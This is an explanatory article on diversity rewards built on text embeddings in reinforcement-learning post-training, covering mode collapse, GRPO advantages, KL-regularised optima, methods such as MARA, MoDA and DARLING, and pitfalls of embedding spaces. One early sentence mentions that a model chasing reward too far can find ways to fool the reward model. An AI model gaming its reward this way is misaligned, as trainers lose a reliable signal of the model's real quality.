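# Diversity rewards built on embeddings in language-model training

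## Why training narrows a model's outputs, and what a diversity reward adds

A diversity reward is an extra term in a language model's reinforcement learning that rewards the model for answering one prompt in several different ways. Researchers add it to counter mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few modes (distinct kinds of valid answer, such as a solution method or a story idea) even though others are as good. Some of these rewards measure difference with embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get nearby vectors. Responses whose vectors are far from the others get a higher reward.

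Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give a small example of the collapse. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for a single suggestion of which store or website to check first for a new leather wallet. They sampled four responses in parallel at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's word probabilities unaltered. All four were "Amazon". That is a reasonable answer, but many other shops sell wallets, and someone who asks again for another idea gets nothing new. They then trained the same model with DARLING, their method, which gives a higher reward to good responses that differ in meaning from the rest. After this training, the model named Fossil, Coach and Bellroy (twice).

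### Reinforcement learning and the advantage

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. All later training is called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into fine-tuning on example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a number, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quality score is the part of that number that depends only on the response itself. It comes either from a checker, which might compare the final answer of a sum with the known one, or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons to predict which response they would prefer.

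Much current work uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in their DeepSeekMath paper and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied it at larger scale to DeepSeek-R1. The model samples a group of n responses to one prompt, and GRPO compares each response's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Aᵢ is the advantage. The update raises the probability of the response if the advantage is positive, lowers it if the advantage is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the advantage is zero. GRPO also clips the update to limit how far a single step can move the probabilities.

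Suppose the four responses to the wallet prompt are "Amazon" three times and "Fossil" once, and a reward model scores each "Amazon" 0.9 and "Fossil" 0.8. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. Each "Amazon" gets an advantage of +0.58 and "Fossil" gets −1.73, so the update makes "Fossil", the one different response, less likely. The size of the gap hardly matters, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. With "Fossil" at 0.89, the four advantages would be the same. Once the model gives "Amazon" four times with the same score, every advantage is zero, so nothing in the rule makes the other shops more likely again.

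### What the usual objective aims at

Trainers rarely want the reward at any price, since a model that chases it too far can lose its fluency or find ways to fool the reward model. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting model:

maximise  E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p is the model in training, p₀ the starting model, and y a response. E[r(y)] is the average reward over p's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀. It is the average of the logarithm of p(y)/p₀(y) over p's responses. A larger β keeps p closer to p₀, even when moving further away would earn more reward.

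This objective has an exact best solution if the model can represent any distribution at all:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For two responses a and b the normalising constant cancels, which leaves the odds:

p(a)/p(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

When β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by exp(5), or about 148. If that response was one-tenth as likely as the other before training, it ends up about 15 times as likely.

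GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even a perfectly successful training run will often collapse, because the target distribution itself puts most of its probability in one place. In the preprint, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), they set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.001, which they describe as a common value, and consider two responses whose rewards differ by only 0.1. If both are equally probable under the reference model, the better-scoring one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other in the target distribution.

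Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among the people who compared responses is enough to create a gap of that size. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarise earlier work which found that annotators also tend to favour text to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability, even between responses matched on correctness. A reward model that learns from such annotators would score the conventional answer slightly higher, and the exponential would turn that small difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

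When two answers earn equal rewards, as they do when a checker gives 1 to every correct answer, the exponential factor is 1 and the odds between them stay where the starting model had them. If one correct method started out 15 times more likely than another, it stays 15 times more likely, and lowering β doesn't change that. Training didn't create this imbalance, as it would with unequal rewards, but it doesn't correct it either.

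Training can narrow a model's outputs more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, even though equal rewards should have preserved the starting odds. That answer was usually "1", which the starting model already favoured.

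Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path training takes. In their simplified model, the push on an answer equals its probability times its advantage. Suppose two correct answers, each earning a reward of 1, have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and the remaining 60% of responses are wrong and earn nothing. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, but the pushes are 0.18 and 0.06. The more common answer gains more probability although it is no better, and its push can grow as its probability rises. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which is true in their idealised setting. In practice, a KL penalty opposes this drift, which also slows as wrong answers disappear because both advantages shrink towards zero.

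The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes only the reward. It sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses above the threshold, it picks as an anchor z the one that the starting model finds likeliest, and it replaces the reward of every good response y with

r(z) + β · (log p₀(z) − log p₀(y))

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels p₀(y), so all good responses end up equally likely. At β = 0.1, a response that was initially 15 times less likely than the anchor gets an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27. In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned to give both answers at nearly equal rates.

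The evidence is more mixed on open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted functionally distinct responses on separate test prompts. The starting model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96, and the two versions of MARA 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors near 0.25. An embedding-based measure of spread fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under GRPO, and to 0.186 and 0.193 under the two versions of MARA.

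MARA also measures rarity by the probability of the exact text. A common idea in unusual words has a low probability too, so it gets the same kind of increase as an unusual idea. Embeddings are intended for comparing responses by meaning instead of wording.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes collapse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the reverse form, KL(model ‖ target), which penalizes a model only slightly for missing whole regions of the target. They add a term that approximates the forward form, KL(target ‖ model), which penalizes every omission heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues found that training with a forward penalty for moving away from the starting model also leads to collapse when β is small. The two results are compatible because *Beyond Mode Collapse* applies the forward form to a reward-weighted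 target and does not change the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Where in post-training the diversity goes

All this concerns reinforcement learning, which is usually the last of several training stages, and earlier stages can reduce diversity more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss stage by stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a checkpoint after each stage, and compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks, from summarization and mathematics to creative writing. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and applied four measures of diversity.

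Their main measure is the average cosine distance between pairs of responses. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model.

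| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity when it learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models. The Instruct line drew on more sources and lost more at the DPO stage. However, Instruct's fine-tuning began from the Think checkpoint, which had already collapsed, and recovered some of the lost diversity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its diversity but was much less accurate. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while Think solved 93%.

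Some of the lost diversity is welcome, since a model that stops making varied mistakes will look less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct responses only. The share of the drop that remained was 83% on a test of following checkable instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems, and less than 10% on another, HumanEval. The narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less useful. A majority vote over 16 responses improved the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24% but Think's by only 0.4%, because near-copies add hardly any information to the first response.

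Users also cannot easily undo the loss of diversity after training. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think models' written reasoning, accuracy fell on hard tasks and the diversity of the answers did not recover. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of everyday questions on which cultural values differ, and that side came to dominate the default answers. With further training, the models also grew worse at taking the opposite side when explicitly prompted to.

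Supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model, though. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on real survey answers and measured how often two independent responses matched, both in the model's output and in the human data. At the start, responses from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human ones. With enough data, this ratio came close to 1 for all four. Fine-tuning seems to reproduce the diversity of its training examples, which is consistent with the steep loss of diversity from two teachers.

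Reinforcement learning can remove more diversity than its small share of the loss in the Olmo results suggests. Even in those results, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct line alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using plain GRPO and a reward model, the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark, fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The type of reward may explain the contrast. Olmo's reinforcement learning relied on verifiable rewards, which often give different responses the same score, while a reward model nearly always scores one good response slightly above another.

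### The steps of an embedding-based diversity reward

A diversity reward acts inside the loop that GRPO already runs.

1. Sample a group. The model writes several responses to one prompt.
2. Embed them. A separate embedding model turns each response into a vector, which the training code usually scales to length 1.
3. Score the differences. Some methods use the cosine distance between responses. Others measure the distance from the centre, which is the average of a set of embeddings, or look for responses in a rare cluster, a cluster being a set of responses that an algorithm, classifier or judge treats as the same kind.
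4. Combine with quality. The method adds the resulting diversity bonus to the quality score, multiplies the two, or pays the bonus only to responses that are good enough.
5. Update. The combined reward takes the place of rᵢ in the advantage, and GRPO proceeds as before.

In the earlier wallet group, the three "Amazon" responses each had a quality score of 0.9 and "Fossil" had 0.8. A diversity bonus could add half the cosine distance between each response and the most similar other response in the group. The "Amazon" responses are identical, so their distance is 0 and their rewards stay at 0.9. If "Fossil" is at a distance of 0.4 from them, its reward rises to 1.0. The advantages are then −0.58 for each "Amazon" and +1.73 for "Fossil", the exact reverse of what quality alone produced. If all four responses had been "Amazon", every bonus would have been zero, because the bonus can only reward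 a mode that appears in the group.

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), makes the responses in a group differ from the start by sampling six responses to each prompt, each under its own instruction of the form "You are role 3". A small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, embeds the final answers. Each response whose quality score clears a threshold then gets a bonus proportional to its cosine distance from the nearest of the other five. MoDA sets the threshold from the starting model's own attempts at the same prompt, and updates the model with GRPO. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 distinct shades, compared with 18 for its starting model, Qwen3-8B. Part of the gain comes from the prompting, because the trained model answered under its different role numbers.

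## Turning responses into vectors

A diversity bonus can only reward differences that show up in the embeddings, so the choice of embedding model and of the text it embeds partly determines what the language model learns to vary.

### How an embedding model learns similarity

An embedding model is usually a small transformer, the same kind of neural network as a language model. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token based on the token and the text around it. It then combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging them. MoDA uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces a vector of 384 numbers.

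Averaging alone doesn't guarantee that similar texts get nearby vectors. Developers of many text embedding models, as *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) notes, train them on pairs of sentences with contrastive learning. Typical pairs are two phrasings of one question, or a title and the passage below it. For a text u with its true partner v₁ and unrelated texts v₂, …, vₘ from the same batch, a common form of the loss is

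loss = −log [ exp(cos(u, v₁)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(u, vⱼ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all m candidates and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose τ is 0.1, the partner has a cosine of 0.8 with u, and two unrelated texts have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. The fraction is 0.99 and the loss is close to zero. If one unrelated text had a cosine of 0.7 instead, the fraction would fall to 0.73, and the update would push that text away.

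A small distance between two embeddings means roughly that the texts would have made a plausible training pair for the embedding model. Such pairs mostly share a topic, as do all the responses to one prompt, so a diversity reward has to rely on the small differences that remain. In the evaluation of MoDA in *Forty Shades of Blue*, responses from the untrained Qwen3-8B to the same open-ended prompt had an average cosine distance of only 0.13.

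Second, the loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding 0.2 to every cosine leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine what a cosine of, say, 0.6 means, and two good embedding models can give very different values for the same pair of texts.

### Scaling to length 1

Most methods next divide each vector by its own length, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This keeps the direction and discards the magnitude. For vectors of length 1,

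‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

so straight-line distance and cosine distance rank pairs in the same order, and no response can earn a bonus merely by having a longer vector.

This scaling seems to discard little information. The cosine loss above does not depend on vector length, so training with it gives length no particular meaning. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets, with and without scaling. Scaling barely changed the results, and the one measure that relies on vector length did worst.

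### Crowded embedding spaces

One might expect unrelated texts to have a cosine near 0. In many models they don't, because the vectors crowd into a narrow cone. Researchers call this uneven spread across directions anisotropy. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured it on a sample of Reddit comments:

| Embedding model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Corresponding angle |
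|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.924 | 22° |
| BGE-base-en-v1.5 | 0.520 | 59° |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.111 | 84° |

Unlike the other two, DeBERTa is a general language encoder that its developers never trained to compare sentences. But the vectors from an embedding product can also be crowded together. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) computed the cosine for all pairs of about 80,000 English words and found that OpenAI's ADA-002 gave random pairs higher values than older sentence encoders did.

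A simple model shows the effect on distances. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a common vector c and an individual part dᵢ at right angles to it. Then

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = ‖c‖² + dᵢ · dⱼ

For unrelated texts the last term is near 0, so their average cosine is about ‖c‖². If ‖c‖² is 0.92, the average cosine distance between unrelated texts is only about 0.08.

In the earlier wallet example, "Fossil" needed a bonus of more than 0.1 to overtake "Amazon". If the two were as far apart as two random comments, the bonus for "Fossil" (half the cosine distance) would be 0.44 with mpnet but only 0.038 with DeBERTa, and GRPO would still make "Fossil" less likely with DeBERTa. A bonus weight tuned on one embedding model can therefore be far too small or too large for another. But when all quality scores are equal, GRPO's scaling turns even trivial differences between embeddings into full-sized advantages.

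A high average cosine does not by itself make a model rank pairs incorrectly. Parupudi's study suggests that ranking errors depend instead on the share of total variance in the single most variable dimension. In the ten models where this share was below 1%, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with reference labels by only 0.001 on average, compared with 0.055 in the nine models above that threshold. BGE's random pairs have a cosine of 0.52, but its variance is well spread across dimensions, and Parupudi found no gain from replacing cosine. The common vector in BGE's embeddings changes the size of a diversity bonus more than it changes which responses look far apart.

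*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that contrastive training usually spreads embeddings out. The best degree of spread seems to depend on the task. The training method doesn't reliably predict the spread, however. In Parupudi's comparison, E5-Mistral's embeddings were crowded despite its cosine training, while those of multilingual BERT, a plain language encoder, were well spread. Measuring the spread of a few thousand embeddings is safer than relying on the model's description.

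### Which text to embed

A reasoning model writes a long chain of working before its final answer, and the diversity bonus can compare whole responses or only the final answers. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) embeds the whole response and lowers the reward of responses that resemble the rest of the group. MoDA removes the hidden reasoning and embeds only the final answer.

| | DRA-GRPO | MoDA |
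|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Mathematics | General instructions and open-ended chat |
| Embedding model | jina-embeddings-v2-small-en | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
| Text embedded | Whole response, with reasoning | Final answer only |
| Response limit in training | 3,584 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Embedding model's input limit | 8,192 tokens | 256 tokens by default |

Which part of a response to embed depends on the task. In mathematics, all correct responses have the same final answer, so embedding only that answer, such as "1007", would give them identical vectors. The differences between methods are in the working. In creative writing, the user sees only the answer, and a bonus for diverse hidden reasoning could reward a model for reasoning in different ways but suggesting the same story each time.

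Embedding the whole response also captures differences that have little to do with method. Chen and colleagues illustrate their case with two correct solutions to a problem about summing a sequence. Both solutions split the sequence into the same blocks, derive the same formula for the blocks' total length, solve the same quadratic equation and add 2,400 and 19, so they represent one mode if a mode is a solution method. The paper describes a "profound semantic disparity" between them, but they differ mostly in tone and the amount of checking. The main text calls the first solution exploratory and the second systematic, while a figure caption and the appendix describe them the other way round.

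Another of their pairs does contain two approaches. The problem asks for the largest remainder when 2015 is divided by a smaller number m. One response tries values of m around 1008. The other also reasons that if the remainder is m − 1, m must divide 2016. An embedding of the full text mixes this difference with everything else in the response. If a model averages 3,000 token vectors, a decisive step of 30 tokens supplies only 1% of them, although the surrounding tokens may also carry some of its content.

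An embedding model's input limit matters because the software usually cuts off text beyond it without raising an error. Chen and colleagues chose their embedding model partly for its long input limit, so their 3,584-token responses fit. MiniLM's documentation gives a default cutoff of 256 word pieces, roughly 200 English words, while MoDA starts to penalise length only after 512 tokens. Unless the training code raises the cutoff, two long answers that differ only beyond it can get the same vector, and changing an answer's opening can raise the diversity reward more than changing its ending.

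Small embedding models are faster, which matters because the model runs on every response at every training step. Chen and colleagues found that embedding six responses per question raised the time per step from about 84 to 90 seconds. The gain in accuracy shrank only slightly when they switched to another small model, Nomic's nomic-embed-text-v1.5.

### Length effects

A text's length can change its vector even when the text fits within the limit. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments, each at least 150 words long, to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the authors and subjects were the same at every length. From the shortest version to the longest, the average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

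In BGE and DeBERTa, the embeddings of longer comments were also closer to the average direction of all comments. A language model trained with such embeddings could get a larger bonus by writing shorter responses, even if they contained no new ideas.

This effect can be large enough to create a false finding. An earlier study by Liu reported that conservative discussion on Reddit became more uniform after late 2022, relative to its earlier trend and to liberal discussion. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed its topic, author and period. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. The same test would work for a diversity reward. If random texts of matching lengths reproduce most of a rise in measured diversity, training has probably changed the length of the model's answers more than their content.

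Other studies disagree about how general the problem is. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) found that the cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when each question was repeated many times. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that repetition can be fairly harmless and that the embeddings of long texts crowd together mainly when the texts mix topics. If so, reasoning traces that switch between approaches would be more affected than long answers on a single theme. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) compared paragraphs with paraphrases of different lengths and found no component of the embedding that correlated strongly with length. It tested components one at a time, so it could have missed a weak effect spread over many of them. But the result also fits the small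 shifts in mpnet, and it suggests that choosing another embedding model may be enough to fix the problem.

### Wording, style and language

Shared words make embeddings more similar even when the meanings differ. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that reuses many of the original's words but means something else. The distractors got inflated similarity scores. Training for similarity reduced this inflation but did not eliminate it.

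Small edits that reverse a sentence's meaning are especially hard to detect with embeddings. Mahajan and colleagues changed single words in generated sentences, using a synonym, an antonym or an added negation. They expected sentence embeddings to move much further when the meaning was reversed than when a synonym was used, but none of the models they tested clearly showed this, perhaps because the sentences shared nearly all their words. A diversity bonus based on such embeddings could be small for two mysteries with opposite endings, "the butler did it" and "the butler did not do it", and larger for two wordings of the same ending.

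Some changes of surface form affect embeddings less than others. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares sentences in standard American English with rewrites in five dialects. In a test on 429 sentences, the rewrites in every dialect stayed closer to the originals than translations and texts with other changes of form did. Translations also preserve meaning, so switching language can increase a diversity score without adding an idea.

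MoDA guards against both kinds of leakage. It penalises responses in the wrong language, and reports that in some cases quality dropped without this penalty because the model began to mix languages. For one base model, GLM-4-9B, the penalty is at least 100 times heavier. In a variant that told the model to begin each response with a different fruit, such as "APPLE", MoDA deleted the fruit before computing the bonus. Otherwise the model would have received some of the bonus for a word that the prompt supplied.

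Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, dropped their first diversity measure because they concluded that embeddings were too sensitive to wording to capture how opinions differed. They trained models to consider questions of opinion and ethics from several roles, such as a student's and then a teacher's, within one response. The measure split the response at the word "Wait", which marked each change of role, then embedded each opinion, scored every pair and averaged the scores.

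This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The paper gives no results for the abandoned measure. Its printed formula also averages cosine similarities while calling them distances, so identical opinions would get the highest score. If the code contained the same error, the reversed sign caused part of the failure. The replacement is designed to measure wording and combines eight statistics of the text, including the share of distinct words, the variation in sentence length and the mix of sentence types. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on the earlier fine-tuning on multi-role examples for varied viewpoints.

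### Projecting out what all responses share

If the responses' shared topic dominates their embeddings, one fix is to remove it before measuring distance. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on automated safety testing.

Let a be a vector of length 1 that represents the task, for instance the scaled embedding of the prompt. The part of a response v that lies along a is (a · v)a, and subtracting it leaves

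v′ = v − (a · v)a

which is at right angles to a. With several task directions, one places them as the columns of a matrix A and computes a matrix Q whose columns have length 1, are at right angles to one another and span the same space. The remainder is then v′ = v − QQᵀv.

In two dimensions, suppose the horizontal axis stands for "a shop that sells wallets". The vertical axis separates online marketplaces (up) from leather brands (down). The task direction is a = (1, 0), and there are three responses:

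| Response | Embedding | After projection | Rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, first wording | (0.96, 0.28) | (0, 0.28) | (0, 1) |
| Marketplace, second wording | (0.80, 0.60) | (0, 0.60) | (0, 1) |
| Leather brand | (0.96, −0.28) | (0, −0.28) | (0, −1) |

Before projection, the first marketplace response is at a cosine distance of 0.06 from the second and 0.16 from the leather brand. After projection and rescaling, these distances are 0 and 2. The two marketplace responses differed only in how strongly they expressed the shared task, and the projection removed that difference. Real embeddings keep hundreds of dimensions after a projection, so the distances rarely reach these extremes.

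Evidence from outside reinforcement learning supports the idea. When Parupudi projected out the dominant directions of crowded models, cosine recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, while well-spread models changed little. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses a related linear method to erase source information from the embeddings of political documents drawn from different sources. Grouping by subject then improved for every pair of sources and all ten embedding models, including MiniLM.

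Rescaling after the projection is risky because it enlarges whatever is left. For example, the almost identical responses (0.9998, 0.02) and (0.9998, −0.02) have a cosine distance of 0.0008, but after projection and rescaling it is 2, the same as between a marketplace and a leather brand. Without rescaling, the straight-line distance between the remainders is 0.04, compared with 0.56 for the first marketplace response and the leather brand.

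Liu and Shu saw this happen in real data with a similar correction, which subtracts the average embedding. Subtraction alone doesn't change the straight-line distance between two embeddings, because the same vector is subtracted from both. But when combined with rescaling, it reversed a genuine effect in a well-known experiment on stories that people wrote with AI help.

The choice of shared direction matters just as much. If the training code estimates it from the group itself and every response names Amazon, the projection removes "Amazon" along with the task, because the responses share both. The bonus then rewards only the remaining differences in phrasing. Estimating the direction from the prompt, or from responses to many similar prompts, is less likely to remove the repetition that the bonus should discourage.

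## Rewarding distance from the group's centre

A simple way to find unusual responses is to average the group's embedding vectors and measure how far each response lies from that centre. A distance-to-centre bonus grows with this distance. Some methods measure from the centre of a response's own cluster instead. Others skip the centre and use a response's average cosine distance from the rest of its group. For vectors of length 1, this often produces exactly the same updates as the distance-to-centre bonus.

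### The spread of a group

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the embeddings of the n responses in a group, all of length 1. Their centre is

m = (z₁ + … + zₙ)/n

Because ‖zᵢ‖² = 1, the squared distance from one response to the centre is

‖zᵢ − m‖² = 1 − 2 zᵢ · m + ‖m‖²

Averaged over the group, zᵢ · m becomes m · m, which is ‖m‖². The average squared distance to the centre is therefore

spread = 1 − 2‖m‖² + ‖m‖² = 1 − ‖m‖²

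If all the vectors are identical, m has length 1 and the spread is 0. As their directions diverge, they partly cancel, so m gets shorter and the spread rises towards 1. Statisticians call ‖m‖ the mean resultant length. They also use an unsquared version of the spread, 1 − ‖m‖. Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae (2025) describe this version in *Keep your distance* as quick to compute but incomplete. Two copies of a vector x and two of −x reach the maximum spread of 1, even though every vector has an exact duplicate.

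The spread also gives the average cosine distance between pairs. The squared length of m is the average of zᵢ · zⱼ over all n² ordered pairs, including the n pairs of a response with itself, whose product is 1. If c is the average cosine over the other pairs, then

‖m‖² = (1 + (n − 1)c)/n

and rearranging gives

mean pairwise cosine distance = 1 − c = (n/(n − 1)) · (1 − ‖m‖²)

The factor n/(n − 1) only corrects for the zero distance between each response and itself. For example, untrained Qwen3-8B had an average cosine distance of 0.13 in the evaluation of MoDA. In a group of six, that distance corresponds to a spread of 0.11 and a centre of length 0.94.

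### The bonus for one response

Let dᵢ be the average cosine distance from response i to the other n − 1 responses. The product zᵢ · m averages the cosines between response i and the whole group, itself included, so

zᵢ · m = 1 − ((n − 1)/n) dᵢ

Substituting this into the squared distance gives

‖zᵢ − m‖² = 2((n − 1)/n) dᵢ − (1 − ‖m‖²)

Within one group, n and m are the same for every response, so the squared distance is dᵢ times a positive constant, minus another constant. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the subtracted constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the multiplier. If the bonus is the whole reward, both versions give identical advantages.

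Suppose the three "Amazon" wallet responses each have the embedding (1, 0) and the "Fossil" response has (0, 1). The centre is (0.75, 0.25), so ‖m‖² is 0.625 and the spread is 0.375. Three of the six pairs are at distance 1 and three at distance 0, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.5, which is 4/3 of the spread.

| Response | Mean cosine distance dᵢ | Squared distance to centre | Advantage from either |
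|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazon" (each of three) | 0.333 | 0.125 | −0.58 |
| "Fossil" | 1 | 1.125 | +1.73 |

If the trainer adds the bonus to a quality score, the two versions are still interchangeable once the weight is adjusted. For a group of four, a weight of 0.1 on the squared distance has the same effect as 0.15 on dᵢ.

### Where the equivalence fails

Taking the square root of the distance changes the advantages as soon as a group contains three or more different distances. Consider the group (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), whose centre is (0.7, 0.4):

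| Response | Squared distance | Advantage | Unsquared distance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), each of two | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.22 | −1.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.85 | +1.67 | 0.92 | +1.54 |

The ranking stays the same, but the unsquared version puts more of the penalty on the response nearest the centre. That response is unique in its group, but it scores below the two duplicates under both versions because it lies between the others. Over many updates, such a penalty can eliminate a central mode.

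When the bonus is multiplied by quality, the choice between dᵢ and squared distance can reverse the update. Suppose the three "Amazon" answers each have a quality score of 0.9, and the fourth response, at (0, 1), is a poor suggestion that scores 0.2. With dᵢ, the products are 0.30 for each "Amazon" answer and 0.20 for the poor suggestion, so the update favours "Amazon". With squared distance, they are 0.11 and 0.23, and the poor suggestion gets the advantage of +1.73. The constant that GRPO would otherwise have subtracted now affects the result, because it is multiplied by a different quality score for each response.

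The equivalence also requires vectors of length 1. The vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, so all their cosine distances are 0. Their centre is (1.5, 0), and the squared distances from it are 0.25 for each short vector and 2.25 for the long one. The long vector therefore gets a larger reward only because of its length.

### Two training results

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng et al., 2026) uses the unsquared distance to train small models for role-play. Its method, PPR-GDE, rescales the distances in each subgroup so that the response nearest the centre gets a bonus of 0 and the furthest gets 1. If the nearest and furthest distances are almost equal, no response gets a bonus, which keeps the rescaling from exaggerating trivial differences. To assess quality, a judge model compares responses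 in pairs, once in each order, and training ignores pairs on which the two verdicts conflict.

Cao and colleagues counted clusters of embeddings among the responses:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE recovered part of the diversity that GRPO lost. The GRPO runs also used a different quality reward, so removing only the bonus from PPR-GDE is a cleaner test. On the 3B model, this lowered the count from 2.27 to 1.84 and raised a score for general response quality from 2.60 to 2.81. In another test, which kept the bonus but replaced the paired comparisons with an ordinary scalar reward, the bonus apparently outweighed the quality reward. The count rose to 7.67, more than twice that of the untrained model, and the score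 for staying in the role's style fell from 4.99 to 4.22.

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) multiplied a quality score by dᵢ. They built this method, DGRPO, as a baseline for their own approach, which trains a second model to write creative hints. They trained Qwen3-8B with DGRPO and sampled 64 responses to each of NoveltyBench's 100 prompts. A separate classifier counted the distinct responses, so the count doesn't depend on the embeddings used in the reward.

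| Model | Mean pairwise distance (× 100) | Distinct responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 12.3 | 18.1 | 90.5 |
| DGRPO | 26.0 | 37.1 | 87.5 |
| DARLING | 11.7 | 20.5 | 93.6 |
| DGRPO with deviation reward | 34.0 | 33.4 | 77.3 |

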